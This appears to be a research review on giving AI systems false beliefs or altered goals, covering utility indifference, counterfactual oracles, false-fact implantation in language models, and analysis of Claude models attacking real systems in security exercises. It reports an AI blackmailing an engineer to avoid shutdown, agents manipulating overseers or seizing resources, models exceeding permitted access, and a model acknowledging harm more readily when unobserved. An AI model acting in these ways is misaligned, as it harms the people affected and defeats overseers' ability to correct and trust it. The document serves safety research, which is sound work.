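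Armstrong looked for a way to make an AI act as if an event were almost certain when its designer correctly believes it is almost impossible. The AI is smarter than the designer and knows everything the designer knows. It must also behave sensibly when the event doesn't happen.

In Armstrong's solution, a signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas. It nearly always gets through, but very rarely the random motion of the gas molecules replaces it with another signal. Armstrong called this event a thermodynamic miracle. The designer makes the AI's utility constant in every world where the miracle doesn't happen. The AI must be unable to cause a miracle or make one more likely.

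The wire leads to a second AI, which turns on only if it receives a particular code of 100 binary digits, called ON. If it receives any other code, it erases itself. People send ON, but there is a tiny chance, ε, that noise overwrites the signal with 100 random digits. These digits match ON with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰.

| What happens in the wire | Code that arrives | Actual probability | Effective probability beforehand | Effective probability after ON arrives |
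|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal gets through | ON | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 |
| Noise replaces it with another code | Not ON | ε · (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0 |
| Noise replaces it with ON | ON | ε · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 |

Before the signal arrives, the first AI acts as if the second will almost certainly never turn on. When ON arrives, as the first AI expected, it now cares only about worlds where noise replaced the ON signal with an identical one. The second AI is running in those worlds too, so the first AI starts taking account of it. Armstrong called this a false thermodynamic miracle, because the AI acts as if a miracle had occurred when the signal got through normally.

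The first AI knows in advance that it will probably have to reverse course. Suppose it can take over the second AI's computers today, which gains 10 if the second AI never turns on and loses 20 if it does, because the first AI then has to give the computers back. By the original utility, the expected result is close to −20. By the changed utility, the gain over doing nothing is

ε · [(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) · 10 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ · 20]

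which is almost exactly 10ε. This is tiny but positive, so the AI takes the computers. It expects to give them back with a probability of nearly 1 − ε, but its actions make no difference to its utility in almost all the worlds where that happens.

A reader asked why the AI wouldn't stop once ON had arrived. Another replied that the AI would still act for the sake of the worlds where noise produced ON, however unlikely they are. The AI behaves sensibly after ON arrives because noise had a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing it. If noise could produce any code except ON, the AI would have no worlds left to act for and would be indifferent among all its actions.

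Armstrong also described a version without the gas. A program runs a copy of the AI to find the probability it assigns to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ codes, then sends the least likely one. If there is a tie, it sends the first in numerical order. The AI can only settle on equal probabilities, because raising a code's probability would stop the program from sending it. People therefore know that a hundred zeros will arrive, while the AI gives that code a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Armstrong preferred the gas because he thought a clever AI might find a way around the computational restrictions.

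### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world. In an example from *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an oracle forecasts that a company's share price will fall to zero, and the company goes bankrupt because its investors and customers lose confidence. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make such forecasts, and a very capable one might write answers that persuade people to give it more power.

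*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle that answers as if nobody will ever read its answer. Occasionally, a random device hides the answer from everyone (an "erasure"). An automated system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

Suppose an oracle estimates a quantity F with an answer o, and its reward is −(F − o)² if an erasure E happens and zero otherwise. Its best answer is then the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads o if E happens, so the oracle can't raise its reward by influencing F. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual world, where people read the answer, to the oracle's reward.

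Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An oracle that earned its reward from published forecasts would have answered 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

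The shutdown also means the oracle doesn't have to act after the disbelieved event happens, because it is no longer running when somebody reads its answer. People can start a fresh copy for the next question. Armstrong pointed out that an oracle is easy to reset this way, while an agent with a continuing task would have to keep acting after seeing something it had treated as impossible.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes distinguish two ways to build such an oracle. It can see the world accurately but have a goal that concerns only a world where its answer stays hidden, or it can be unaware that people will read its answer. They think the changed goal is much easier to achieve, because training on erased answers should produce it. But they would prefer the false belief if someone could make it reliable, since an AI that doesn't realise it can affect the world is easier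 to keep harmless. Removing the relevant knowledge is difficult, because the oracle might work out its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) puts the false assumption into the model the system plans with. Erasures then happen only in that model, so people never have to hide a real answer.

### When being unread means something else

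The oracle's answers go wrong if the fact that nobody read an answer is evidence about anything else. Suppose a device erases 1% of answers at random, and people also fail to read an answer whenever there is a power cut, which happens one time in a thousand. If the designer rewards the oracle whenever nobody reads its answer, the effective probability of a power cut is 0.001/0.01099, or about 9%. The oracle will then predict a factory's output for tomorrow as if a power cut were 91 times as likely as it is. If the designer rewards the oracle only after a random erasure, the effective probability stays at 0.1%.

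After an erasure, people still want an answer, so they may ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle can anticipate this, and its answer will then account for the effect of the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that people must not ask again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would hold back, since they could easily rephrase the question.

Several oracles can cause the same problem without repeated questions. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have one and both ask about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if its own forecast were hidden but expects people to see the other's. For the company that would have made 6, a forecast of 6 from one oracle would lead the other to forecast 7.8, which would lead the first to forecast 8.88. Their forecasts would agree only at 10.5, the self-fulfilling value the design was supposed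 to avoid. A comment under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests the owners would have to coordinate their random devices so that both forecasts stay hidden on the same occasions.

Very rare erasures are also a problem. Suppose the device erases one answer in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that an intruder will fake the record of an erasure. If the reward depends on the record, the oracle will answer as if an intruder had faked it, because an intruder is about a thousand times more likely than the device to have produced that record. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar argument about models that predict what would follow from an observation. If the observation is less likely than the existence of a hostile superintelligent AI that could fake it, the model may predict what that AI would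 do.

The same paper considers asking a model trained on data up to 2022 what would have followed a nuclear war in 2020. The model knows there was no such war. It might treat the question as hypothetical, as intended, but it might also conclude that the question is about a fictional world or that someone has manipulated the records. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows asking an AI to suppose that its answer will be deleted, as long as this doesn't contradict what the AI has learned. If it does, the AI has to work out a probability given something impossible, and any answer is acceptable.

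### Harm in the worlds the agent neglects

People almost always live in the worlds that these agents neglect. Such an oracle gets zero reward whenever people read its answer, so it has no reason to avoid an answer that would hurt them. A commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that it might happen to produce a message that persuaded people to release it, especially early in training, when it has received few rewards and tries answers more or less at random. Another commenter replied that nothing in the design pushes the oracle towards such messages, so it should be very unlikely to find one by accident.

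Critics also questioned whether the automated scoring system could withstand a superintelligent oracle, since people can't check an answer they have agreed not to read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using a second copy of the AI to judge whether showing people the answer would do harm. The second copy's judgement does not affect the first copy's prediction.

An agent that can do more than answer questions has more to sacrifice. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes an AI that should pursue one goal if people press a button and another if they don't. Before anyone reaches the button, a three-sided die determines whether a hidden mechanism will block it, press it automatically or leave it alone. The first two results are equally likely and extremely rare, and the AI gets utility only if one of them comes up. It has no reason to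 influence whether people press the button, because their choice makes no difference in the cases where it gets utility.

But the AI then acts as if the button had no connection with what people want. Suppose someone offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if the button's final position doesn't match what people intended. If both goals value money equally, the AI will pay up to 50 cents for it, even though the ticket almost never pays out.

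Like the agent that plans for a failed signal, this agent prepares for how people would react if the button failed. If they might use bombs, it has a reason to manipulate them psychologically beforehand, even though the button almost certainly works. According to the post, both problems arise because the AI ignores the outcomes that have nearly all the probability, which distorts how it treats anything correlated with the button press. The author would prefer a design that doesn't rely on a rare event, but isn't sure that one exists.

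Using an independent random device doesn't solve this. The die reveals nothing about the past, but it breaks the usual link between people's intentions and the button, and the AI acts as if the two were really unconnected. The oracle's erasures break only the link between its answer and the reader, and the oracle shuts down before it can exploit the difference.

### Forecasts for people who read them

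Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the assumption that nobody reads an answer is false as soon as we read it. If our reaction affects the outcome, the answer describes a world where nobody read it instead of the actual one, as it did for the company that made 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

A forecast about the wrong world may be what we want when we ask for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that they can then prevent from coming true. An oracle's forecast that a river will flood a town unless somebody acts is useful if it leads the town to build a barrier and stay dry. But an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn needs a forecast about the real world.

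Heitzig proposes that the oracle account for how readers will respond to its answer. Often, several different answers would each come true if people read them. For example, a founder's start-up might have a 0.1 chance of success if the oracle announces 0.1, and a 0.9 chance if it announces 0.9. An oracle free to choose between them could steer events, so Heitzig has it report a range of values chosen by a fixed rule. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the forecast that would be right if the oracle gave no information to the value reached by asking repeatedly until the answer stops changing. For the company, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

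In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also let their system forecast the effects of its own answers. They try to prevent manipulation by never rewarding the system during training for what happens after people use its predictions. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of dangerous predictors, such training is unlikely to produce a system that would cause serious harm. The system also estimates how much each prediction would add to the risk of harm, and withholds the prediction if the increase is above a set limit.

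## Giving a language model the false belief directly

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Whatever beliefs and goals it has come from its training, since nobody writes a utility function or a table of probabilities into it. A designer who wants to change only its beliefs or only its goals first has to find out whether any single pair of probabilities and utilities fits the model's answers and choices.

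### How well one belief and one goal fit

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments. Three questions were about how likely something was, such as a certain player being the werewolf. The other thirteen required decisions that depended on it, sometimes as bets. They inferred one number per case, the model's degree of belief, from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, a probability the model stated directly worked over 90% as well as a number inferred from all the other answers.

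This method lets each question have its own threshold for acting, so a good fit doesn't show that the model has a single utility function. Weaker models did use different thresholds for equivalent decisions, often requiring a higher probability to act when the stakes were presented as a bet than when the same stakes were presented as costs of mistakes. This difference was largely absent in the strongest models. A model's belief could also vary between runs. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, the reasoning they had written before stating a probability accounted for roughly half the variation in those probabilities.

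A stated probability may also leave out things the model knows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations about four medical problems. If the probability sums up everything a model knows about a patient's condition, adding the model's diagnosis shouldn't improve a prediction based on that probability. It did in all 16 combinations of model and problem, reducing prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two settings. The test allows any utility function that depends on the diagnosis and the patient's true condition. An agent with fixed weights and one with the matching false belief would therefore both pass if they reported their probabilities honestly.

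*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) infers models' goals from their decisions by treating the probabilities they state as their beliefs. If a model misstates its beliefs, the inferred goals can be wrong too. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever it states a probability above 0.2, but it actually believes the probability is 0.5 when it states 0.2. It will seem to regard a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, although it regards them as equally bad. All the models in the study struggled to describe the weighting of errors that best explained their own decisions, or to adopt a weighting that the researchers gave them.

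Models are more consistent when they choose between two outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each model and subject predicted an average of 94% of seven models' held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

The equivalence between goals and beliefs assumes that an agent keeps the same probabilities when only the stakes change, but small language models often don't. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models the same evidence with different costs. In one case, the model had to decide whether to offer a student support, where unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000. Support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

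When the models had to answer without reasoning first, mentioning the costs moved their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability the models gave in the same answer. Further training reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 and made the decisions more consistent, though less so when the costs were presented in an unfamiliar form. If a designer changes the goals of such a model, its stated beliefs may change too.

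### Implanting false facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of making a model believe something false. The first is to assert the false claim in the prompt, the text a model reads before answering. The second is to edit the parts of the model that seem to store the relevant fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, is to continue the model's training on thousands of invented news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treat the false claim as true.

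The researchers mostly used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 invented documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model kept bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. The documents described a whole world in which the fact was true, which partly answers Armstrong's worry that a designer who changes one belief has to adjust many others. For example, documents about a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance could state whether a year is still the same length.

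The researchers measured how deeply the model believed the false fact in three ways. They first checked whether it used the fact in related reasoning. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

Next they challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, by asking it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, and by having another model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true.

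Editing the model mostly failed. Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on the documents used most of the facts and defended them, sometimes trying to persuade the model arguing against them. The warning about false training lowered their belief only slightly, and longer reasoning made little difference. One model recalled that people commonly recommend 350°F but still chose 450°F.

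Models adopted plausible facts most successfully, especially invented recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated it.

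Standard probes classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, which tested for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, detected most of the falsehoods. It missed only the invented events from after the model's original training data ended, and three of five earlier ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief. For example, the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces inside a model, and that simple tools can be used to identify the subject from them.

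*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested whether models could be given a false belief for a single conversation by training them to accept the facts in a marked part of the prompt. The models believed these facts more firmly than facts in an ordinary prompt, but were more easily argued out of them than out of facts learned through the usual training on documents.

### Which tests can tell a belief from a preference

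Suppose one model believes that bakers use 450°F, while another knows they use 350°F but prefers cakes baked at 450°F. Both would set a smart oven to 450°F. But only the first would overestimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens, because the second has no reason to think that bakeries run them hotter. Questions about indirect consequences of the belief therefore distinguish the two models better than tasks where they choose the temperature.

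Resistance to challenge shows how firmly a model holds its position, but a model can hold a preference as firmly as a belief. In a debate, a model that believes bakers use 450°F would argue that they do, while a model that only prefers 450°F could concede that they don't and keep its oven at that temperature. Probes test belief more directly, since the second model should represent "bakers use 450°F" as false. But models prompted with a false fact also passed the standard probe and then abandoned the fact under pressure, so passing the probe isn't enough to show belief.

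A model whose goal is to convince people that it believes the fact would be harder to detect, because it could also fake its estimates. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, rather than crisp beliefs. If so, a designer has to measure the tendency that matters for their purpose.

Forecasts would be a good measure for a designer concerned about shutdown, as they were for the nursery systems. A model that has learned from documents that its developer has disconnected all the shutdown switches should predict no shutdowns next month. A model that has learned not to care about being shut down should predict a realistic number. Slocum and colleagues did not make this comparison. They tested only beliefs about facts, and acknowledge that safety applications may also require implanting beliefs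 about what is right.

### Documents that teach values

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used invented documents to make Anthropic's model Claude behave better. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas, including one in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, which describes in detail Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). Others were stories about AI systems behaving admirably, which did not focus on blackmail. Together the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

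Taken literally, many of these documents state facts about Claude, such as what Anthropic wants it to be like, how it tends to behave, or what it prefers. These facts affect a model's behavior only if it identifies with the Claude in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, where safety training has left gaps, the model treats a dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaves like the AIs in science fiction. In a test involving sabotage, Claude did behave worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. If a model acts partly by predicting what its character would do, giving it a new belief about that character works like giving it a new goal.

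Hu, Wright and colleagues found a similar effect in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Training a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its rewards, without demonstrating it, could make the model exploit such flaws more or less often.

But learning what Claude values doesn't fully make a model share them. After document training, models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Still, the experimental models that remembered the constitution better tended to do better on the blackmail test.

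Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas. In their examples, a model without this training decides that it must prevent its shutdown to keep serving its assigned goal, and that blackmail is the most effective way. The trained model also accepts that the shutdown is coming and considers blackmail, but rejects it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. That looks like a change of goal, since the two models describe the situation in much the same way. But these are single examples, and a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice.

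Document training may have lowered the blackmail rate by changing the model's beliefs, its goals or both. The model might blackmail less because it now doubts that the threat would work, or because it suspects a test. Researchers could ask it, before and after training, how likely the threat is to work and how likely it is that the scenario is a test. If its choice changes while its honest estimates stay the same, a change in its goals is the better explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content.

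### Misjudging the situation or not caring about it

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July Anthropic had said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its new explanation was that their reasoning was biased towards interpretations that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless about causing harm.

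Misjudging the situation and not caring about it can lead to the same action. Suppose an action gains 1 if a system is simulated and loses 99 if it is real. An agent that gives real harm its full weight stops once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the system is real. If it gives that harm only 1/99 of its full weight, it doesn't stop until the chance is above 50%.

Anthropic tried to separate beliefs from goals by editing the records of three incidents and rerunning the models from chosen points. The edits were meant to change a model's beliefs without changing its goals.

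| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the systems were real | It suggested they might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Internal research model | A statement placed in its reasoning that the systems were real, or that they were simulated | It stopped within ten turns in every run if they were "real" and in none if they were "simulated" |
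| Claude Opus 4.7 | Further evidence that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the company in 23% of runs, almost always only reading information |

The internal research model's actions depended on what it believed, which suggests that it mainly misjudged the situation. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, but assumed it had permission and almost never checked.

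Mythos 5 looks more like a model that didn't care enough, because its actions stayed the same when its statements changed. It did stop using its original method when an edit stated outright that the system was on the public internet, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Stopping at that point doesn't show that it cared enough, because even the delivery system that gave closed days a weight of 0.001 planned normally once it was certain that the bridge was closed.

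A model that continues after saying that a system "might be real" isn't necessarily indifferent, since "might" could mean 1% or 90%. Researchers could learn more by strengthening the evidence in small steps and asking the model each time how likely the system is to be real. They could also show the same evidence to separate copies that aren't working on the task. If the model's estimates are much lower than the copies', it is misjudging the situation. If it continues even when its own estimate is high, it doesn't care enough whether the system is real.

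Anthropic has some of these measurements for Mythos 5. Separate copies judged that 79% of the outputs the model had seen came from real systems, but the model clearly recognised only about 1% as real in its own reasoning. When Anthropic asked it at one point, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. These estimates may not be honest, because the model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer.

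A model's goal of finishing a task may itself distort its beliefs, much as the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested stated different probabilities when the consequences of mistakes changed. Changing only the stakes could show whether this happens. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end the exercise without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. If such an offer also made a model interpret the same evidence more accurately, that would suggest that its goal of finishing had been distorting its beliefs.

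Momentum may also affect whether a model stops. A reminder about which systems were part of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Neither a fixed belief nor a fixed weight explains this difference.

Anthropic also tested newer models in simulated exercises. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they thought the harm was real.

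### Whether to deceive a model

To test safely whether a model cares about real harm, researchers have to convince it that a staged situation is real. This is probably the best argument for deceiving models. The researchers who gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about its grader also had to mislead at least one copy to learn how much o3's honesty depended on reward. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* gives another argument, that false beliefs could deter a model from trying to take over. The model would have to worry that people had planted some of its beliefs as a trap, and this would deter it most from plans that a single mistake would ruin.

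One drawback is that a false belief can affect answers that people rely on. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The model may also stop trusting what people tell it. Slocum and colleagues found that document training still works on models that know about the technique, but they warn that a sufficiently intelligent model might learn to recognise implanted facts. If it then distrusted invented documents in general, documents about its constitution might also lose their effect.

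Some invented documents become more accurate as models learn from them. A document that says Claude refuses to blackmail people is wrong about a model that usually blackmails people, but training on such documents may make it true. Training doesn't disconnect a shutdown switch, so a false document that says the switch is disconnected stays false. Deceiving models has practical drawbacks whether or not they have interests of their own. If they do, deceiving them may also be wrong in itself.

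When a developer tells a model in an emergency that the systems in front of it are real, the developer needs the model to believe it. Suppose one task in a hundred involves real systems, and the developer always says so when it does. If the developer also says so in 1% of tests, a model that hears it should think there is about a 50% chance that the systems are real. If the developer says so in half of all tests, the chance is only about 2%. This loss of trust is most dangerous when a model already cares too little about real harm. With the stakes in the earlier example, a model that gives real harm its proper weight would still stop at 2%, but one that gives it 1/99 of that weight would carry on.

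The developer could promise never to say this falsely. But if every real task came with the statement, the model would know it was in a test whenever the statement was missing. The developer can avoid this by making the statement only in emergencies. If it appears in one real task in a hundred and never in a test, a model that trusts the promise can be sure the task is real when it sees the statement, and learns almost nothing when it doesn't.
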